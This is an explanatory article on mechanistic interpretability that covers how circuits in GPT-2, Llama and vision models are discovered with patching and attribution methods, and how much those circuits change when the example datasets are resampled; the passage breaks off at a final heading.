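# How neural circuit findings depend on the examples used, and abstaining on unstable components

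## What is a neural circuit, and how is it found from examples?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the components of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of this research studies circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or recognising a crocodile in a photograph. Because researchers can't identify a circuit directly from the network's weights, they run the network on a set of examples of the behaviour, measure how much each component contributes on those examples, and keep the components that contribute most. A different set of examples often yields a different circuit from the same network.

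### The network as a graph

Circuit researchers describe a neural network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, is tiny by current standards but still the usual test subject in this field. Text enters it as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The heads and MLPs are the nodes. Each node's input is the sum of the earlier nodes' outputs, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. At the end of the graph, the model gives each possible next token a number, called its logit, and the token with the highest logit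 is the most probable continuation.

A circuit is a subset of this graph. Some methods select nodes and others select edges, so "component" here means any node or edge that a method can keep or drop. The researcher chooses how fine the units are, and may work with whole attention heads or single neurons.

The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

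### From a set of examples to a circuit

Defining a behaviour takes more than one sentence about Mary and John, so Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for names, places and objects, and filled the gaps at random. The examples used to represent a behaviour during the search are called the concept dataset. The search also needs a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For IOI, this is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 generated prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

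Each clean prompt then gets a corrupted partner, which keeps the wording but removes the information that the behaviour relies on. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, "Sally", so that Sally gives the drink to Mary or John. No name now occurs twice, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely and the logit difference falls to around zero. Wang's team instead replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in the benchmark paper *MIB* that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, since picking the right name over a random one is a different problem from producing the right name.

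With the pair in hand, the researcher can test a component by activation patching:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activation of every component, meaning the vector of numbers it passes on.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the activation of one component with the stored corrupted value.
3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual and read off the logit difference.

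The score of the component is the change this causes:

score(e) = M(clean prompt, with e set to its corrupted value) − M(clean prompt)

Here M is the logit difference. If overwriting an edge lowers M from 3.5 to 1.5, that edge carried a good part of the information about which name had already appeared. If M doesn't change, the edge had no effect on it for this prompt. Some scores are positive because GPT-2 small contains heads that make the right answer, "Mary", less likely, and corrupting them makes it more likely. One could also switch a component off by setting it to zero, but later parts of the network may never have received a zero there, and the change in M can then reflect the unusual input more than the missing information. This is why Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from another prompt.

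A single prompt pair gives each component a score for that pair only. To score components for a behaviour, the usual procedure averages each component's scores over the whole concept dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain that this average is an estimate of the quantity of interest, which is the component's expected score over all prompt pairs that could represent the behaviour.

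In the final step, selection, the researcher ranks the components by average score and keeps the top fraction K, such as the top 1% of edges (top-K selection). The data determine neither K nor the ranking method, so the researcher must choose both. Ranking by signed score favours components that help the model, while ranking by absolute size also keeps those that hinder it. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute size and build the circuit with a greedy search, because they found that this gave better circuits than simply keeping the top K. They then delete any node left without an incoming or outgoing edge. Every variant marks each component as either in or out of the circuit, so a component just above the cut counts as much as one at the top.

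### Faithfulness and sufficiency

To check a circuit, researchers turn the patching around. The model runs on the clean prompt again, but this time everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the corrupted run, so that only the circuit carries clean information. Hanna and colleagues express the outcome as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ its score on corrupted prompts, and m the score with only the circuit intact. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means that it does as well as the full model. Wang's 26 heads, tested with a slightly different intervention that replaces the other heads by their average activations, reached a logit difference of about 3.10 against the full model's 3.56, or 87%.

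Sufficiency is how well the model still performs the behaviour when only the circuit is left working. It overlaps with faithfulness, and the literature does not clearly separate the two, but faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model. A circuit that favours "Mary" twice as strongly as the full model does has a faithfulness of 2, so it matches the model poorly even though it is entirely sufficient for the task. Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem of scale by measuring circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

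### ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG

Exact patching is slow even for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. Patching each edge on 1,000 prompt pairs takes over 32 million runs. Most methods in this field are designed to avoid doing that many runs.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and removes edges one at a time, working back from the output towards the input. To test an edge, it replaces the edge's activation with the corrupted value and measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the full model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a preset threshold, the edge stays out for all later tests, so each result depends on which edges have already been removed. On a task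 about years called Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also report that results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and that, in one case, the order in which the algorithm visited the edges changed the outcome.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced for circuit discovery, gives up on running the interventions and estimates them with gradients. A gradient tells how fast the model's loss L (here the logit difference with its sign flipped) changes when an activation moves a little. EAP multiplies that rate by the distance the activation would have to move:

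EAP score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is the edge's activation on the clean prompt, z′ its activation on the corrupted one, and ∇L the gradient on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges for a prompt pair at once. The estimate is crude. On a task of completing Python documentation, in a model small enough for exact patching, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did overall, which suggests that getting the most important edges near the top matters more than getting each score right.

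EAP's characteristic failure occurs where the loss is flat at the clean prompt but changes further along. The gradient there is close to zero, so EAP rates the edge as unimportant, although actually corrupting it would do a lot of harm. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method of Hanna and colleagues, takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averages:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L at step k, for k = 1, …, m

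At each step, the model receives a blend of the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens. With the chosen setting of m = 5 steps, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. A second variant blends the activations inside the model instead of the inputs, which takes longer on deep models.

The extra steps help more on some tasks than on others. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they contained 1,000 edges, and at 100 and 200 edges, removing unconnected nodes left no circuit at all. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to one essential edge, from the input to the first MLP. On IOI, EAP-IG improved little on EAP. With the logit difference as the target, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

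### Image models and the recurring tasks

The procedure is simpler in image networks. The components are usually channels, each of which responds to one visual pattern wherever it appears in the image. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of one class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, as its concept dataset, with no corrupted partners. It scores the channels at the output of each residual block (a group of layers that adds its result to its input) in one of three ways: by average activation, by a gradient-based measure of relevance to the prediction, or by rank among the other channels on each image. It then keeps the highest-scoring fraction of channels in every layer.

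To measure sufficiency, they set all channels outside the circuit to zero and count how often the network still predicts the right class. Researchers who study language models have mostly moved away from this kind of intervention. The test also uses only images of the target class, so a pruned network that predicted "African crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score for the crocodile circuit.

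Four tasks recur in the studies of how stable circuits are.

| Task | Clean example | Corrupted example | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to … | Sally gives the drink | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Preference for verbs that agree with the subject |
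| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | The start year ends in 01 | Probability of end years 42–99 minus that of 00–41 |
| One ImageNet class | Photographs of African crocodiles | None | Share of these photographs that the circuit classifies correctly |

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the Greater-Than task and traced the behaviour to a circuit in which the last MLPs of GPT-2 small raise the probability of years after the start year. The three language tasks are convenient for experiments that need hundreds of datasets, because a program can generate any number of prompts and check the answers, but they are very narrow. Tasks with the same name can also use different data. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues sampled 2,000 sentences with varied structures, whereas Méloux and colleagues generated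 simple pairs of singular and plural nouns.

### Which methods lead, and which ones stability studies tested

For years, each new method was evaluated differently, so Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to evaluate them all the same way. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It also keeps a private test set whose IOI prompts contain names and objects absent from the public data. Because researchers can choose how large a circuit to keep, MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and draws a curve through the results. It summarizes the curve with two scores, CPR, which is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD, which is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). A method whose circuits matched the full model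 at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

EAP-IG did best on average on both measures when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Later that year, three teams entered the circuit track of a public competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the competition. The strongest entries built on EAP-IG. One averaged its scores with those of related methods, and another recomputed the scores on resampled examples and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign.

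By late 2026, methods that learn a ranking of components through training had taken the lead. One of them, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), gives every component an adjustable score. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps the highest-scoring components largely intact, blends the others towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. In September 2026, it ranked first on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

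A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits produce, on average over all sizes, more than five times the full model's effect. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) attribute most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR to this overshoot. Their own method, JuntaLearner, corrupts whole sets of components together, because a component scored alone can look unimportant when another component takes over its role. On MIB's public test data, JuntaLearner's circuits had an average CMD of about 0.24, against 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits. The 2025 EAP-IG circuits had a CMD of 0.22 or less on every model and task, but they consist of edges while JuntaLearner's consist of nodes, and MIB's way of counting size puts nodes at a disadvantage. The leading method therefore depends on whether one wants circuits that perform the task strongly or circuits that behave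 like the model, and EAP-IG does not look obsolete for the second purpose.

Most research on circuit stability has tested the older methods. Méloux and colleagues test EAP, both variants of EAP-IG, and a shortcut that takes the gradient only at the clean and corrupted prompts, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Anani and colleagues use EAP-IG for language and the channel rankings for images. Both papers predate Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner, and it is still unclear how far their findings apply to learned rankings.

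## How much does a circuit change when its examples change, and why?

Researchers measure how much a circuit depends on its examples by running the same search on many versions of the concept dataset and comparing the resulting circuits. With EAP-IG on small language models, pairs of circuits from resampled datasets overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether that is low depends on how overlap is measured and how much two circuits would overlap by chance.

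### The Jaccard index and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). For two circuits A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they contain 25 different edges between them, so J = 15/25 = 0.6, even though each circuit contains three quarters of the other. Differences in size lower the index too. When a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 20-edge one, J is only 0.5.

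Suppose now that each circuit keeps a random fraction k of the network's components. A given component is in both circuits with probability k² and in at least one with probability 2k − k², so for a large network

expected J ≈ k² / (2k − k²) = k / (2 − k)

Two random circuits that each keep 70% of the components have a Jaccard index of about 0.54. If they each keep 1%, the index drops to about 0.005. An index of 0.56 would therefore be barely above chance for the large circuits but far too high to be chance for the small ones.

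Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, writes the same formula using edge counts and gets a chance level of 0.0031 for circuits with 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. In Mahale's experiment, which mostly varied the search settings, circuits overlapped by 0.14 on average. That is 45 times the chance level, but two circuits of equal size with this overlap share only about a quarter of their edges. Mahale therefore warns that beating chance at this scale shows little.

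### Three ways of changing the examples

The main evidence on resampling comes from Méloux and colleagues, whose paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They studied IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, and they changed the examples in three ways:

- **Bootstrap.** They drew 100 datasets from the original one, each of the same size, picking examples at random with replacement. Some examples then occur several times and others not at all.
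- **New datasets.** They generated fresh sets of prompts for the same task.
- **Paraphrases.** They reworded the prompts but kept the task. They did not do this for subject–verb agreement, where a grammar-based program generates the prompts.

For each dataset, they built a circuit with the greedy search of Hanna and colleagues. They started with a target of 30 edges and raised it, up to 2,000, until the selected edges connected the input to the output. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with these values would share about 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges.

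The averages combine very different cases. The table shows the overlaps for the eight combinations of model and task that Méloux and colleagues report for both the bootstrap and new datasets. It also shows the size of the circuit from the original dataset and the circuit error (lower is better).

| Model and task | Edges | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
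|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
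| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The perfect overlap in the last row comes from a circuit with only one edge. Since the search requires a path from input to output, that edge must connect them directly, bypassing every attention head and MLP. Such a circuit can hardly explain how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. Without this row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

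The other circuits are also tiny, so their chance level is practically zero and changing a single edge changes the index a lot. Replacing one edge of a seven-edge circuit lowers J from 1 to 6/8 = 0.75. This may partly explain why the IOI results for Llama-3.2-1B are so uneven. Their mean overlap under the bootstrap is 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of circuits are much more alike than others. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps cluster around several values, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the search may settle on one of several distinct circuits for the same task.

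They also report that circuits are more stable in GPT-2 small than in the larger Llama models, and suspect that circuit discovery becomes less reliable as models grow. The evidence for this is weak because IOI is the only informative comparison. GPT-2 small has no Greater-Than result in these comparisons, and its agreement circuit is a single edge. Instruction tuning made no systematic difference.

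### Why did the bootstrap change the circuits most?

The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task with the highest bootstrap overlaps. On the five model-task combinations that all three tests cover, the average overlaps are about 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is even larger than in the overall averages. Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is very sensitive to the particular sample.

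Paraphrasing may change circuits less than bootstrapping does because it leaves much of each example intact. If an edge gets an unusually high score on one prompt because of the names in it, and the reworded prompt contains the same names, the score will probably be high again. A bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original examples, because the chance that n random draws all miss a given example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or roughly 1/e. It also includes some examples more than once. An unusual prompt can therefore be left out of the data used to find one circuit and counted three times in the data for the next.

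This doesn't explain why new datasets also gave much more stable circuits than the bootstrap. Statisticians designed the bootstrap to imitate drawing new samples, so statistical theory predicts that average scores will vary about as much under either method, even though a new dataset replaces every example. If the datasets are equally large and come from the same source, the circuits should overlap about as much in both cases.

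The difference more likely comes from the data. For IOI and Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues used both a ready-made dataset from Hanna and colleagues and program-generated prompts, and the bootstrap seems to have drawn on the ready-made dataset. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, bootstrap circuits had an error of 0.66, while circuits from new datasets had an error of 0.15. But the circuit from the original dataset already had an error of 0.65 before any resampling, so resampling can't explain the difference.

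Subject–verb agreement allows a fairer comparison, because all its prompts come from one generator and the errors are nearly equal. The overlap in the two Llama models rises from 0.66 and 0.69 under the bootstrap to 0.80 and 0.77 for new datasets. The average gap is about 0.1, less than half the 0.23 gap between the headline figures. The 0.561 figure is therefore good evidence that EAP-IG circuits can change a great deal with their examples, but it is a poor guide to how much they usually change.

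### Is 0.8 a good bar for stability?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that circuit studies routinely report the mean Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling, and suggest a threshold of 0.8. In their own experiment, seven of the eight combinations fall below it, and only the single-edge circuit passes. With new datasets, four of the eight reach the threshold.

Reporting the index is sensible, but a fixed bar means different things for circuits of different sizes. From the chance formula, random circuits reach 0.8 once they keep about 89% of the components. At 70%, they don't pass, but their chance level of 0.54 is already most of the way there. One can correct for this by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement a method covers:

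corrected overlap = (J − chance) / (1 − chance)

The correction leaves an index of 0.8 at 0.80 when a circuit keeps 1% of the components, but lowers it to 0.57 when the circuit keeps 70%.

The 0.8 threshold can be too strict for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a circuit of K edges gives a Jaccard index of J = (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is below 0.8 whenever K is less than 9. For seven-edge circuits, like those for IOI in the Llama models, the mean can reach 0.8 only if at least a fifth of the pairs are identical, even when all the other pairs differ by a single edge. Circuits of 200 edges reach a mean of 0.8 even with 22 edges replaced in every pair. A mean Jaccard index is hard to interpret unless the study also gives the circuit size and the chance level.

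### How noisy scores become different circuits

A component's score for a behaviour is an average over examples. If the scores on single examples have standard deviation σ, the average over n independent examples typically differs from the true mean by about σ/√n, the standard error. How unstable a circuit is therefore depends first on the size of σ.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much each edge's score varies across individual prompts in GPT-2 small. With exact patching, the standard deviation was about half the mean. EAP lowered both, but it lowered the mean more, so the standard deviation was larger than the mean. One plausible reason is that EAP's single gradient falls on a flat part of the loss for some prompts but not others.

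With 100 examples, the standard error is 5% of the mean when σ is half the mean, and 10% when σ equals the mean. In the second case, reducing the standard error to 5% takes 400 examples.

A 10% error matters because researchers use the scores to decide whether each edge is in or out of the circuit. It would do little harm if they treated the scores as rough measurements. Noise doesn't change the decision for edges far above or below the cut-off, but it can for edges close to it. Anani and colleagues describe the same problem for components selected by a fixed top-K rule.

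Suppose two edges, A and B, are candidates for the last place in a circuit. Their true mean scores are 1.00 and 0.90, and their scores on single examples vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their average scores over n examples has a mean of 0.10 and a standard error of √2/√n.

- With 100 examples, the standard error is 0.141. Assuming a normal distribution, B comes out ahead in about 24% of samples.
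- With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.045, and B comes out ahead in about 1.3% of samples.

Two researchers who each draw their own 100 examples will pick different edges about 36% of the time, since either may be the one who gets B. Real scores aren't independent, because both edges process the same prompts. The order flips in 16% of samples of 100 if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and in 28% if the correlation is −0.5.

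Removing a single example can be enough to change the circuit. Suppose that edge A averages 1.00 and edge B averages 0.90 over 50 examples. On one example, A scores 6.00, 5 above its mean, while B scores its usual 0.90. Without that example, A's average falls to (50 − 6)/49 = 0.898, so B, still at 0.90, takes A's place in the circuit. Such an extreme score would be very rare under a normal distribution, but a less extreme example can have the same effect if A scores high on it and B scores low. For instance, removing an example on which A scores 2.5 above its mean and B scores 2.5 below also reverses their order, by a tiny margin. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, if B again scored 0.90 on the removed example, A's score would have to be about 100 above its mean to reverse the order.

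Deletion differs from random resampling because someone could choose which example to remove. A dataset may give the same circuit in nearly every random resample and still contain a few prompts whose removal changes the circuit.

A flip that exchanges one edge for another lowers the overlap between two 20-edge circuits only to 19/21 = 0.90, but the search itself can make the difference larger. Methods such as EAP-IG also delete unconnected nodes, so if the flipped edge was an attention head's only outgoing edge, the edges leading into that head are deleted too. If a flip removes five edges from a 20-edge circuit in this way and five others take their place, the overlap falls to 15/25 = 0.60. ACDC has a similar weakness, since an early difference in which edges it removes affects all later decisions.

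### More examples help

If sampling noise is a main cause, larger concept datasets should give more similar circuits. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in vision transformers, image models with attention heads and MLPs like those of language models. They searched for circuits with a version of ACDC. To make the corrupted version of each photograph, they cut out the object and used an inpainting model to fill the gap with plausible background.

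Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches per image class at each of five dataset sizes, from 8 to 128 photographs, using a different sample each time. The mean Jaccard index rose with every increase in size. They credit the greater variety of images in larger datasets, but averaging over more examples would have the same effect even without added variety.

Even with 128 photographs, circuits for the same class differed between runs. Of the edges, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class, while many others appeared in some runs and not others. Edges that start at attention heads were especially unstable. The paper suggests that when several components do similar work, small differences in which one the search keeps may add up over the run.

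A larger dataset isn't always available, so another option is to filter out edges with unreliable scores before selection. An entry to the 2025 circuit competition, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), recomputes each edge's average score on R bootstrap datasets. It keeps the edge only if the interval

μ ± 1.96 · s/√R

lies entirely on one side of a threshold, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the R recomputed averages. Dividing by √R makes this interval much too narrow as a measure of sampling error. The standard deviation s is already an estimate of the standard error, and dividing it further makes the interval shrink towards zero as the computer does more runs, however few examples there are. For edge A with 100 examples, s is about 0.1, so the interval should run from roughly 0.80 to 1.20. With 100 bootstrap runs, the formula gives 0.98 to 1.02.

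The filter removes edges whose scores could be either positive or negative. A and B both have clearly positive scores and only their order is in doubt, so the filter would not resolve their order even with a correct interval.

### Less noisy scores: CEAP

The scoring method can also change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which corrects an approximation in EAP-IG. Like EAP-IG, CEAP takes the gradient at K points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, but it combines the gradients differently:

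EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP score = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is the edge's activation at step k, g_k is the gradient of the task measure with respect to that activation, and both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed by the same amount in every step. In a real network, the activation may barely change for most of the path and then jump. CEAP therefore multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step.

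Wu and colleagues show with a small example that this can reverse a ranking. Two branches of a network, here called P and Q, add up to the output, and the input moves along a path in three equal parts:

| Part of the path | Change in P's activation | P's gradient | Change in Q's activation | Q's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

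P's activation moves furthest in the middle part, where it has no effect on the output. Adding up change times gradient, P contributes 2/3 to the output and Q contributes 1, and these are also the CEAP scores. EAP-IG gives P the total change of 5/3 times the average gradient of 2/3, or 1.11, and gives Q a score of 1. It ranks P first, although patching Q would change the output more. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times as large, which doesn't affect the order.)

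Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when their effects add up, and that EAP-IG can misrank them. The theorem is about the order of scores on a given pair of prompts, so it doesn't by itself imply that CEAP's scores vary less between datasets. They argue that EAP-IG is a noisy version of CEAP. This is plausible, since the error from equal weighting depends on how the activation moves on each prompt, but it needs an experiment.

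They prepared about 10,000 prompts for each task and drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement. They ran both methods on each subset and compared the four circuits in pairs, which gives six Jaccard values at every circuit size. They kept the templates separate because they had found that different templates activate different circuits. The tasks were again IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, and the models were GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B.

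CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, or more. Wu and colleagues present the overlaps as curves for each template and model, without an overall average, so the size of the improvement is hard to summarise. A method could also score well on this test by returning the same circuit for every task. Wu and colleagues also checked how well CEAP's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, and found CEAP comparable to EAP-IG, with no consistent advantage. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP did better with smaller circuits on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive.

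This test is less demanding than the bootstrap of Méloux and colleagues. Each search used 1,000 prompts from a single template, and there were only four subsets. Both methods also took 200 steps along the path, whereas Hanna and colleagues used 5 for EAP-IG, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with fewer steps. At an equal number of steps, CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, so it is a reasonable replacement even if the gain is modest.

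Reducing the variation in scores stabilizes the ranking, as adding examples does. If a new method halved the standard deviation of A and B from 1 to 0.5, their order would flip in 8% of samples of 100 instead of 24%, the same improvement as using 400 examples. But the gain depends on how far apart the two means are. If B's true mean were 0.99 instead of 0.90, reducing flips to 1.3% would take 100,000 examples at the original standard deviation, or 25,000 at half of it. With tens of thousands of edges to rank, some will almost always lie this close to the cut-off.

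## Do two different circuits mean two different mechanisms?

When two searches on the same model and task return different circuits, the choice between them may be arbitrary. The network may contain several routes to the same answer, and each search may have kept a different one. In that case, either circuit can be used to explain or control the behaviour. Alternatively, the model may process the two sets of examples in different ways, so that each circuit covers only some of the inputs. The evidence so far suggests that the choice is arbitrary when the examples differ only in how common their words are. It also suggests, less conclusively, that the model uses different mechanisms when the sentences differ in structure.

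### How redundancy makes the choice arbitrary

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the heads that copy the remaining name, called name movers, have backups that become active when researchers disable the originals. This self-repair distorts the scores of single components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the two groups in the usual way, the original name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. The team then repeated the measurement while holding various later components at their clean values, which kept those components from compensating. The originals scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

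Redundancy also explains how a pruning method can keep either of two edges. Suppose edges C and D leave the same attention head and carry the same information, and the model needs only one of them. ACDC tests C first, with a threshold of 0.00063. Because D still carries the information, removing C raises the KL divergence only slightly, by 0.00060 on one set of examples and 0.00066 on another.

- At 0.00060, ACDC removes C. It then has to keep D, because nothing else carries the information.
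- At 0.00066, ACDC keeps C. Removing D then costs almost nothing, so D goes.

The two circuits perform the task equally well, but each contains an edge that the other lacks. A larger dataset could make ACDC keep the same edge every time, but the other edge would still work just as well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many equally good circuits a network can contain, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, so even a researcher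 who had chosen one circuit would have no unique account of what it computes. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible answers satisfy all the criteria.

Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

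These counts probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. Circuits didn't have to be minimal to count, so some of the 85 are likely other circuits in the set with a few harmless parts added. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks at once, so these counts may not apply to them. But the experiment shows that reproducing the model's output perfectly isn't enough to identify a single circuit, even without sampling noise.

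### When only the words change

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same effect in real language models using a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random words, so there is no pattern to continue.

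Because the rule is the same whatever the words are, Bayat Makou and colleagues could vary only how often the words occur in the models' training data. They sorted words into four frequency bands, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that draws on all four. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they generated three datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

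Two circuits from the same frequency band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. At 0.385, two circuits of equal size share only about 56% of their edges, even though the task, band and method are the same. Both values are far above chance, which is about 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.01 for the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, by 0.013 to 0.032. This gap was statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps.

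Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether those edges do anything specific to their band. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by about one point. In the smallest model, which is poor at the task, 81% transferred. An edge that ACDC found only with rare words is therefore nearly as useful for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization.

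Whole circuits were less interchangeable than this suggests. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower bands, which contain the rarer words, were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the two higher bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. That is plausible, but replacing one circuit with another can still reduce accuracy.

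Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the activation from the final position of one prompt into another prompt, and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. They conclude that the bands' internal representations are interchangeable. But these figures are for the layer where patching worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By the last layer, the model has already computed the answer, so the patch shows little about how it did so. The results for the two largest models are slightly more informative, because two more layers come after the patched one.

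### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

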